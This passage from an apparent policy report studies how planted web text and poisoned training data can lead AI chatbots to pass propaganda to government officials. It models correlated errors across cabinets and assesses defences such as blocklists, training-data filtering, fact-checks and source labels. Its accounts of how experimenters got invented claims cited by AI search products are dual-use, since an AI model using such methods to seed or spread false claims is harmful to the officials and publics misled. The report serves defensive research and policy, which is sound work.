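| Head of unit | Can open the website and see that it is three weeks old | May assume that the embassy reported the movement |
| Defence intelligence analyst | Knows that the claim is public and unconfirmed, and can compare it with satellite images | Can still check the images, but may think the claim came from an ally with better ones |
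| Official in another ministry who also used a chatbot | Can see that both ministries relied on one website | Sees two ministries reporting the same movement |
| Minister | Knows that the case for suspension depends on one doubtful report | Reads the movement as an established fact |

Officials can correct either memo if the government has clear images from that week and somebody checks them. Including the source matters most when there are no such images, because the age and anonymity of the website may be the only warning. The embassy also knows exactly what to investigate if the memo includes the source.

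The source named in the memo might be an invented institute, so the memo should also say how the official found the claim and whether anyone has confirmed it independently.

The label affects models too. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) found that models were more likely to raise concerns about surveillance, trust or hidden motives when Russia or China endorsed a policy, even though the policy was the same. If the brigade report carried the name of a state broadcaster, a model might raise similar concerns about it. An operator who hides the state connection avoids that reaction. The label could also lead a model to discount a true report, so the claim itself still needs to be checked.

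Even a careful check can miss slant. Suppose Norvia really had moved one brigade for an annual exercise and Sudria had moved two in the same week, but the article mentioned only Norvia's move. Satellite images would confirm every statement in the article, and a memo that cited it properly would still mislead the minister. Somebody would have to ask what Sudria's army was doing to notice the problem.

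## How far could one campaign bias many cabinets at once?

Nobody has measured this, but a calculation using partly measured figures gives a sense of scale. Suppose ten cabinets ask a model about a subject on which planted text fills a data void. On the assumptions below, one of the ten would accept the false claim on average, whether they shared a model or used ten equally fallible ones. Sharing a model mainly makes it more likely that many cabinets accept the claim together. The chance that at least five do so is 0.16% if their errors are unrelated and about 12% if the model gives them all the same answer. The real figure is probably between the two, and it is far lower for everyday questions.

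### The chance for one cabinet

A cabinet accepts a planted claim only if four things happen. It has to ask about a subject on which somebody has planted text, the text has to reach the model's answer, the model has to present the claim as true, and the staff have to miss the error. The probability that all four happen is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened.

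For data voids, the middle two factors come from the Global Disinformation Index's audit. They are the share of answers that repeated a claim and the share of those answers that presented it as true. Their product is about 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 5 (0.70 × 0.28) and about 0.34 for Mistral Large (0.71 × 0.48).

The other two figures are assumptions. Nobody knows how often ministry staff miss a planted claim, so this illustration assumes they miss half. If the question is certain to concern a seeded subject, the chance that the office accepts a planted claim, using Claude's rate, is 1 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. If only one question in 50 concerns such a subject, the chance is 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.002, and an office that asked the model 1,000 questions a year would accept about two planted claims.

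The 0.20 may be too high because it includes some disputed claims, but a different kind of test produced a similar figure. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented a concept, published articles about it on nine websites, and questioned ten AI search products for a week. The articles contained distinctive names, phrases and numbers as markers, and at least 66 answers included one. That is about a fifth of the answers on the concept, if each of the study's three topics accounted for a third of its 1,004 answers. The two measures are not identical, because an answer can include a marker and still express doubt.

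### Ten cabinets with the same question

Suppose ten cabinets ask what happened at Kessen while it is still a data void. Each has a 0.10 chance of accepting the false story, so the expected number that accept it is 10 × 0.10 = 1. This is true whether or not their errors are correlated.

If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly five cabinets accept the story is 252 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.0015, where 252 is the number of ways to choose five cabinets from ten. Adding the chances for six to ten cabinets gives about 0.0016, or about one in 600.

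If the model gives every cabinet the same answer, there is a 0.80 chance that the answer doesn't present the story as true, in which case no cabinet accepts it. There is a 0.20 chance that all ten cabinets receive the story as fact. Each cabinet's staff then have an independent 0.5 chance of failing to catch it, so the chance that at least five of the ten fail is 638/1,024, or about 0.62. The overall chance that at least five cabinets accept the story is therefore 0.20 × 0.62, or about 0.12.

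That is roughly 75 times the chance with independent errors. The increase comes from correlated error, in which a common cause leads several advisers to make a mistake together. But sharing a model also lowers the chance that at least one cabinet accepts the story, from 65% to 20%. Whether the errors coincide may not matter much for a decision that each government takes alone, such as an export licence. For a joint decision, such as sanctions or a vote at the United Nations, five mistaken governments at once are much more dangerous than five spread over several crises.

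The results depend heavily on the assumed figures.

| Model presents the claim as true | Staff miss it | Chance for each cabinet | At least five of ten, independent errors | At least five of ten, same answer for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.0016 | 0.12 |
| 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.000002 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.02 | Below 0.000001 | 0.0003 |
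| 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.021 | 0.20 |

The third row uses the rate at which chatbots supported Kremlin claims in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, which included some well-covered subjects. The last two rows show how much the result depends on the staff. If they catch nine errors in ten, even a shared mistake hardly ever reaches five cabinets. The West Point cadets did about that well, but on an easier task.

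The figures in the table also depend on the ten staffs checking independently. If they all rely on the same news agency, they may all miss the story or all catch it. At the original rates, the chance that all ten cabinets accept it would then rise from 0.0002 to 0.10.

### Does a shared model give everyone the same answer?

The Index's 0.20 is an average that two very different patterns could produce. Claude might present a false claim as true in one answer out of five on every question, so ten cabinets that asked the same question would get nearly independent answers. Or it might always fail on one question in five and never on the others, so all ten would get a false answer if they asked one of the questions it fails on. Mistral's four kinds of answer about Volnoye look more like the first pattern, but they cover only one question.

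The audit by Alyukov and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how correlated errors are between copies of Gemini, which supported a false claim in 14 of its 104 answers. If those 14 had fallen at random across the questions, two copies would have disagreed about 23% of the time. They disagreed 17% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.27, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The estimate is very uncertain because there were so few false answers, but it is well below 1.

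Asking the same question again can also bring up different sources. *Ask Again* (2026) found that the source websites for two answers to the same question overlapped by an average of 54% for ChatGPT, 38% for Gemini and 85% for Perplexity. The answers changed less than the sources. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, two ChatGPT answers from the same search query scored 0.82 when they cited the same sites and 0.77 when they didn't. Two ministries may therefore get similar answers even when the cited sites differ.

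Real governments would differ more than copies of one chatbot do. One ministry may ask in Japanese and another in English, and the language can affect the answer's slant. One may ask whether Norvian soldiers attacked and another why they did. Some would add embassy reports, or use an older or customised version of the model that can't search the web. Governments whose use is public also use different models. Singapore's foreign minister uses Claude, and the French armed forces use Mistral. No public record shows ten cabinets putting such questions to the same model.

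### Different vendors, similar mistakes

Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

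Models may be more likely to share errors on obscure subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others outvoted it too often.

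Hard questions can produce this pattern without any deeper connection between the models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues used, allowing for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. Jo and colleagues also found that this method can hide a real connection. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, questions that all of them got wrong counted as difficult, so the models appeared unrelated.

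This dispute matters less to cabinets than to researchers. If a data void makes a question hard for every model, cabinets that use different models will still get it wrong at the same time. But the explanation affects the remedy, because switching vendors can't make the question easier.

More recent models also share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 test cases. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

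Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent models by dividing the number of models by 1 + (number of models − 1) × correlation. Three models with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4, independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that total above 1.8. Adjusting for difficulty made almost no difference to the correlations among leading models, but the team judged difficulty by the errors of smaller models, which may fail on different cases.

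These correlations can replace the all-or-nothing assumption in the ten-cabinet example. In the revised example, all ten cabinets get the same answer some of the time and independent answers the rest of the time, in the proportions that produce each correlation.

| Correlation between the answers | At least one cabinet accepts the claim | At least five accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 65% | 0.16% |
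| 0.27 (rough estimate for copies of Gemini) | 53% | 3.5% |
| 0.56 (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) | 40% | 7% |
| 1 (the same answer for all) | 20% | 12% |

The two figures in the middle rows are not comparable, because the Gemini figure comes from false claims about politics and the other from ranking answers. They therefore don't show that three vendors are riskier than one. On a single task, sharing a model does increase the risk. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that two programs written by the same model failed together more often than programs written by different models. But combining different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

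How far one campaign could bias many cabinets also depends on which models they use. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the similarity of 38 models by how much a compression program could shorten their answers when it processed them together, since answers with shared patterns compress better together. The least similar pairs still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. On Russian propaganda, the Estonian benchmark reported by The Decoder showed large differences between vendors.

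None of these experiments gave several commercial models the same planted page. The closest is *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), which supplied fixed evidence to models from two families. A Gemma model and a larger Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes, although the researchers had expected a fact-checker from the other family to make different mistakes. The comparison involved only a few models, but it suggests that a second vendor's model is a weak check when it reads the same pages.

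### One source, several chatbots

A campaign can therefore reach many cabinets even if they use different models, as long as those models find the same planted text. In the clearest example, Liu and colleagues published articles about a concept they had invented, and eight of the ten search products cited them within seven days. The researchers used ordinary accounts with no special access, though they chose websites that the products already cited often.

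The effect on the answers varied by product. Once each product began citing the articles, markers appeared in 53% of Grok's answers, 10% of ChatGPT's, 6% of Google's and none of Perplexity's. DeepSeek never cited the articles. Ten cabinets using a mix of these products would not all have received the same false account.

An earlier hoax also affected models from several vendors. The researcher Osmanovic Thunström published fake papers about a disease called bixonimania. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT all treated it as real, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*. Futurism reports that ChatGPT later described the disease as probably made up, but a few days afterwards said it was real. In the Demos audit, the models from five vendors all cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice favourably at least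 once, Nilsson-Julien reports, although 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

Some vendors also share a search engine. The programmer Willison reported in 2025 that Claude's web search used Brave, and Mistral had announced that Le Chat would use it too. Brave, which sells access to its index, says it is one of only three independent, global-scale search indexes in the Western world. It has an interest in emphasising how few there are, but if the number is roughly right, planted text that ranks well in one index could reach the customers of several AI companies.

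Products that share an index can still give different results, because each selects which pages to read and cite. When Liu and colleagues compared the 20 sites that each product cited most, the average overlap between two products was only 20%. Some pairs overlapped much more. Google and Grok, for example, shared eight of their ten most-cited sites. Chinese and English-language products cited largely different sites. A campaign on English-language websites would therefore reach cabinets that use Western chatbots more easily than those that use Chinese ones.

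### A sudden crisis

Of the four chances, a crisis most increases the first, the chance that a question concerns a seeded subject. If that chance is normally one in 50, the fire at Kessen could make it nearly certain for every foreign ministry that follows the region. They would all ask about the fire on the same morning, before journalists had reached the river and perhaps before their own embassies had reported.

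Search companies recognise this as a distinct problem. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (Robertson, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has three warning banners for data voids, including one for subjects on which the results are changing rapidly. When Google introduced such warnings in 2021, its search liaison said they appear when a topic is moving fast and "a range of sources hasn't yet weighed in", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Starts Warning Users If Search Results Are Likely To Be Poor*.

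The attacker is also short of time. The products that cited Liu and colleagues' articles took between 24 hours and more than five days to do so for the first time. By then, reliable reports on the subject may have appeared. Suppose that all ten cabinets use the same model, but only five use products that have found the false article by Tuesday morning. The chance that at least five cabinets accept the story is then 0.20 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.006, because all five of those staffs would have to fail to catch it. If the article had reached all ten cabinets, the chance would be 0.12.

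Planted text sometimes reaches AI search products much faster. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research topic. The firm published posts about it on five websites within 28 minutes, and one AI search product cited a post within an hour. This was a single purchase, and the other products may have been slower. An attacker who causes the crisis can also publish background articles days earlier and add the false report on the night of the crisis.

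The error may not last long, but in two days governments can recall an ambassador, move troops or issue a joint statement. These actions are harder to reverse than a chatbot's answer.

### A slow tilt

Planted text could also make many answers slightly less favourable to one side without introducing a false claim. The four-step calculation doesn't fit this case, because staff may have no error to catch.

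Suppose instead that ten cabinets each make 50 close decisions a year that affect Norvia. If a bias in their shared model raises the chance of a decision against Norvia from 50% to 52%, it changes ten of the 500 decisions on average. But chance alone typically moves the yearly total of decisions against Norvia by about 11 in either direction, so nobody could detect the bias by counting them. These figures are invented too, and they show only that a small shared bias could matter and remain hidden.

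Producing such a tilt on a well-covered subject would be hard for a web campaign. Liu and colleagues also planted articles that took a position on an already widely discussed topic. Only three of the ten products cited them, and after the first citation only 3.5% of answers contained a marker, compared with 32% for the invented concept. A search for markers could miss a subtle change of tone, but the gap is large. Chinese state media have probably produced a broad slant, but they had control over publishing that a web campaign lacks.

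Models can share a bias even if nobody has planted any text. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o and older versions of Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. On average, all three overestimated the events' likelihood, and the correlation between their errors was 0.77. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens. But if several ministries asked whether Norvia was about to attack, a shared tendency to overestimate could skew the answers they all received.

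Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT, human forecasts on the platform Metaculus moved towards the models' forecasts, but the link was no longer significant once Spiro allowed for both moving towards the truth. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than the models and have little reason to copy them. Officials who use a model to draft memos every day may be easier to influence than these forecasters.

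### What limits the attacker?

Reaching many cabinets also makes discovery more likely. If all ten receive the false story and each staff has an independent 50% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one does is 99.9%. The governments that miss it benefit only if one that caught it warns them in time. An ally might warn them within hours, while a rival might say nothing. A government that finds the error may also assume that no other government has made the same one.

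A shared model can make problems easier to detect and fix. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that when all employers use one hiring algorithm, faults may be easier to find and remove because the results trace back to a single system. Similarly, a vendor that discovers a planted page could block it for every government that uses its product.

The same concentration helps the attacker prepare. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a model in which an attacker gains most from manipulation when there is only one system to manipulate. If many cabinets use a public chatbot, a propagandist can open an account, see which sites the chatbot cites, publish there and check the result. Liu and colleagues followed these steps. Their results suggest that volume alone is a poor strategy. In one comparison, the chatbots did not use 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site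 for a week, while single articles on sites they often cited appeared in their answers.

Getting a page cited is easier than controlling its effect on the answer or on policy. When Liu and colleagues planted articles about an invented product, the search products that had begun to cite them did so in 36% of answers but included a marker in under 5%. The effect on policy is even harder to predict. Jensen and colleagues found that models' advice depended on which country was asking, so the same false report about Norvia could lead one government to impose sanctions and another to offer mediation. It could also persuade Norvia's allies to send troops, the opposite of what Sudria would want. An attacker who only wants confusion has an easier task because they don't need to control the outcome this closely.

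The attacker's own government may also use the model. OpenAI found that Russian influence operators have used ChatGPT, and analysts elsewhere in the Russian government might consult it too. Few of them would know which stories a covert unit had planted. A Chinese attacker has some protection if its officials use Chinese search products, because Chinese and English-language sources are separated. This separation offers less protection in training, because developers everywhere can use Common Crawl, so text planted for foreign cabinets could end up in the models that advise the attacker's own cabinet.

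## Which defences work, and who decides what is filtered?

Blocking known propaganda sites keeps them out of a chatbot's search results, but in the only published trial, the number of answers that agreed with the sites' claims did not clearly fall. Fact-checks look more promising, though they may come too late in a crisis. One European developer has filtered Russian propaganda out of its training data, but has not tested whether the resulting model is less biased. Every filter also depends on somebody's judgement about which sources to exclude. AI companies, governments and organisations that sell lists of sources make these judgements, often without publishing their reasons.

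### Blocking sites in search

The Global Disinformation Index tried blocking a list of 191 sites in Claude's searches. Blocking reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to 1 of 34, but the number that agreed with the contested claim rose from 10 to 13. The Index says the numbers are too small to show a difference. They are also too small to rule one out, since by a rough calculation they fit anything from a fall of 14 percentage points in the share of answers that agreed to a rise of 31.

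Blocking the source of a claim may not keep the claim out of a chatbot's answers, because other sites may have repeated it. Suppose a chatbot company blocks the website that invented the Kessen story. By then a regional blog has summarised it, and a news aggregator has republished the summary under a new headline. Neither site is blocked, and neither links to the original. The chatbot now finds two sources with no visible tie to the propagandist, so the claim may look better supported than before.

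Lawfare describes a real case in which false stories accused Ukraine's president of buying luxury properties with stolen aid. The stories named a hotel and casino in Cyprus, a villa in Tuscany and a superyacht, and fringe outlets repeated those names until they were tied to the accusation across the web. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that NewsGuard sees this kind of repetition as an obstacle to cleaning training data. A filter could look for the claim instead of the site, but somebody would first have to identify and check the claim, and nobody will have done that by the morning after an event such as a fire.

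The list also has to cover the right sites. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), who work with a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search products during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. They found that 34.6% of the Russian-language answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of all citations to such sources, and most of the rest led to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. A list of covert sites would therefore have missed most of these citations.

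Checking whether a list works takes more than counting links. In the Index's tests, Claude searched in two ways and only one produced citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources Claude had used.

Blocking can also remove reliable reporting. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes two days of informal tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The tool checks each site against a blocklist that Anthropic maintains, and it blocked the BBC, The Economist and Reddit before requesting a page. CNN's own server rejected the tool's request. Anthropic does not publish the criteria for its list, and other Claude products may behave differently. If the BBC had the only reliable report from Kessen, a chatbot that could not open it could draw only on less reliable sources.

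### Filtering the training data

The clearest example of a developer removing propaganda before training is TildeOpen, the Latvian company Tilde's 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) write in *TildeOpen LLM* that, as far as they know, nobody had done this before.

They first removed pages in every language that came from banned websites, including outlets under EU sanctions, sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, and the Pravda network. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics with a statistical method that groups texts by the words they tend to share. They deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

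Bergmanis and colleagues filtered Russian-language text by topic mainly because Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, so the Russian-language web over-represents the official view. They argue that a model would learn that view as if it were a consensus. They did not filter their other languages by topic, because people can publish competing views in them.

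The topic filter deletes whole topics, so it catches copies on any website. Site lists can't do this, and most of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues traced was on ordinary websites. But the topic filter also deletes independent reporting and private arguments in Russian about the same subjects. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums.

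Nobody knows whether the filter worked. Training a second model without it for comparison would have cost too much, and the team did not test the finished model for political bias. They warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda.

Developers who want a narrower filter could start with an audit. DFRLab recommends checking archives such as Common Crawl for known propaganda before training, particularly for smaller developers, who rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it strictly. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* reports finding propaganda even in datasets that others had already cleaned, and advises developers to look beyond English. An audit costs far less than retraining a model, but one limited to known web addresses will miss copies on other sites, as a blocklist does.

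### Filling data voids

Another defence is to publish good pages rather than remove bad ones. Wack's working paper reports more errors where reliable sources were scarce, so adding reliable sources should help. NPR reports that Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve models' answers.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* measures this effect in 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabricated stories from eight influence operations. The models rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked and 76% of the others. Overall, 3% of answers repeated disinformation, and another 16% did not make clear whether the story was true. Because so few answers repeated disinformation, most of the improvement must have come from clear rejections replacing vague answers.

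Part of the gap may arise because fact-checkers tend to choose stories that have already spread, which journalists are also more likely to have covered. The group of fact-checked stories is also small, since the overall rejection rate of 81% implies that only about 18 of the 63 stories had a fact-check. But the models often echoed the specific wording of corrections published before their training ended. That suggests the fact-checks themselves had some effect, although the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

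In a crisis, a new fact-check can help only if chatbots find it through search. The quickest remedy at Kessen would be for a news agency or an embassy to publish a short, dated account in plain text, in each language that officials are likely to use. If Norvia's government published the account, Norvia too would be a state writing text for chatbots to find, but readers could at least see who wrote it and check it against other evidence.

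Until such a page exists, telling officials to search for themselves may backfire. In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, the researcher Kylan Rutherford describes an earlier study of search engines. The study found that searching helped people judge misinformation when the results included reliable links, but could make them believe it more when there were few reliable links.

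Publishers who block AI crawlers make voids more likely, more so in training data than in search. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) examined the crawler instructions of 6,368 leading websites in November. Of these, 17.8% blocked Common Crawl, 16.8% blocked OpenAI's training crawler and only 6.7% blocked its search crawler. The sample covers popular sites of every kind, so it doesn't show how much news is missing. Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers, including wanting payment for their work. Propagandists don't have that reason, and the Pravda network configures its sites to let crawlers in.

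### What a ministry can do itself

A ministry can control how its staff use AI answers, but not what is on the web or in a model's training data. The simplest rule is to keep a source attached to every claim in a memo until the memo reaches the minister.

Somebody has to open the page the chatbot links to, note its date and publisher, and check that it contains the claim. Copying the link into the memo is not enough, because the page may not support the claim. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the cited sources.

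Officials can find both errors and omissions by asking a model the same question in several languages. In September 2026, Policy Genome asked models why Romania had annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election. In two of three rounds, Qwen3.7 Plus confirmed the annulment in Russian but denied it in English and Romanian. When asked about Russian interference in French elections, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned recent attacks on possible 2027 candidates in English, Russian and German, but not in any of its three French answers.

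Comparing answers across languages has limits. Policy Genome found no meaningful difference between languages on two questions about US elections, and it warns that a model can give the same wrong answer in every language. Adding Russian to the comparison also brings in more Russian state media. In the Latvian study, hostile-state sources appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Those answers were generally factual, so an analyst might still want the Russian version, provided the memo identifies its sources.

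Comparing answers from several AI models helps most when the models draw on different web pages. EU DisinfoLab describes a test of 675 queries to five AI systems in Germany. For news searches, ChatGPT and Perplexity relied mainly on journalism, while Claude, Gemini and Google's summaries made more use of government and civil society sources. An official should therefore compare the models' sources before counting how many of them agree.

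Developers' assurances can't replace a ministry's own tests. In statements to NPR, Meta said it filters training data, Anthropic said Claude is designed to note disputed claims, and OpenAI pointed to its rule that the assistant should use reliable sources. In those statements, none of the companies gave an error rate or explained how it decides which sources are reliable.

The most direct test is to plant a harmless invented claim in a private collection of documents and see whether the tool repeats it. The ministry should not put the claim on the open web, where other people's models could be trained on it. Testers can find where a problem comes from by changing one thing at a time.

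| What the ministry changes | What stays the same | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an invented report to the documents | Model and question | The planted text affects the answer |
| Asks "why did it happen?" instead of "did it happen?" | Model and documents | The tool accepts false assumptions |
| Translates the question | Model and documents | The answer depends on the language |
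| Uses another vendor's model | Question and documents | The second model may catch some of the first one's errors |

Each version needs several runs, because answers vary by chance. The ministry also needs many different claims, because asking about one claim 60 times would mainly measure consistency. Even with 60 unrelated claims, a tool that fails on 5% of claims would pass all 60 about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05).

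*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims across five subjects prone to misinformation. It scored the credibility of the sources they cited and, separately, whether those sources supported the answers. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited unreliable sources more often on sensitive subjects. Those rankings are now old, but a ministry could run the same two checks on a current tool.

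The ministry should keep its test questions private. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said some of its answers had changed. Such fixes may help users who ask those exact questions, but they make a published test a poor guide to how the product handles new ones.

Governments have published little that shows whether they take any of these measures. The Latvian study comes closest to an official source, but it covers what voters see and does not examine what ministers read.

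### Who draws up the list?

Whoever decides which sources a model may use also shapes the advice it gives. If a ministry's tool excludes every Russian outlet, its analysts may never see Moscow's account of an event, and they won't be able to tell from the answer that it is missing. Errors in a blocklist are hard to notice because the blocklist also removes the evidence of them.

AI companies already decide what is filtered. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) cites an analytics company's finding that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from an average of 3.83% to 0.52% within weeks in August 2026. OpenAI did not explain the change. Klonick and DiResta see no malice in it, but point out that one product decision can change the answers hundreds of millions of people receive, without their knowledge. A tool could pass a ministry's tests in July and use different sources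 in August, so the ministry needs to repeat the tests.

Governments also decide what is filtered. Bergmanis and colleagues describe removing sanctioned sites from TildeOpen as "a legal obligation and not a research decision or an editorial choice". The EU rules they cite ban broadcasting and distributing certain outlets' content, but less obviously cover training a model on it. The topic filter is clearly an editorial choice, because no sanction requires a developer to delete every Russian document about war or history.

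Some list-makers also have a financial interest. NewsGuard sells data for such filters. The Global Disinformation Index describes a list of high-risk publications as its core output, and according to an encyclopedia entry, *Global Disinformation Index*, its funders have included the British Foreign Office and companies that license the list. The organisation says that it reinvests any surplus, and its *Report March 2026* (2026) gives neutrality, independence and transparency as its principles. As a not-for-profit, it has no motive of private gain, but it still needs income and benefits when people believe that its list is necessary. Its trial is more credible because the reported result does little to help sell the list.

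The dispute over such lists has become political. Critics of the Global Disinformation Index see its ratings as a threat to free speech. The US government used an immigration policy to ban the Index's chief executive, Clare Melford, from travelling to the United States. When a federal court suspended that policy in 2026, the Index welcomed the decision as a milestone for free speech. A ministry that adopts one organisation's list therefore takes a side, even if unintentionally.

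A list of sites to filter can be accurate about every site on it and still leave out sites from some countries. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. This is evidence of an attempt to influence chatbots, but there is no measured effect on their answers. A list of Russian, Chinese and Iranian sites would not include it, and a government might be slower to list an ally's covert site than a rival's.

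### Labelling instead of removing

State-controlled outlets also publish facts that analysts need. Li and colleagues had a model compare coverage of Crimea with each account's country of origin hidden. In its comparison, Russian state-controlled media described the Kerch Strait Bridge through technical specifications and construction dates, while Ukrainian state-controlled media described it as a link to illegally annexed territory. An official estimating the bridge's traffic capacity would want the Russian figures, but one drafting a legal opinion would need to know that the Russian account leaves out the annexation.

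A label lets the official use the figures while knowing whose account they come from. Even the Index, which proposes removal as a partial solution, says that a chatbot may cite a sanctioned site if it names the source and puts the claim in context. Claude's answer about Volnoye did both. A model that could not read Russian state media might not know that Russia had made the claim.

Chatbots don't yet label sources reliably. In the Latvian study, they rarely identified state-affiliated sources as such. Labels also miss the best-disguised sources, because an invented institute has no visible link to a state until somebody exposes it. Somebody also has to decide which label each source gets, and State Media Monitor's reclassification of Voice of America shows that reasonable labels can change from one year to the next. But labelling lets officials see a source and question its label, which they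 can't do if the page has been removed.

Removing sites is easier to defend when they hide who runs them, as fake newspapers and imitation encyclopedias do. A company can exclude them for their false identity, which investigators can document with server records and page code, so nobody has to judge the opinions they publish. For broadcasters that openly belong to a state, adding a label usually loses less information than removing them. A company that removes or labels sources could publish its list, the reason for each entry and a way to appeal, so that a ministry could see what its AI tool leaves out.
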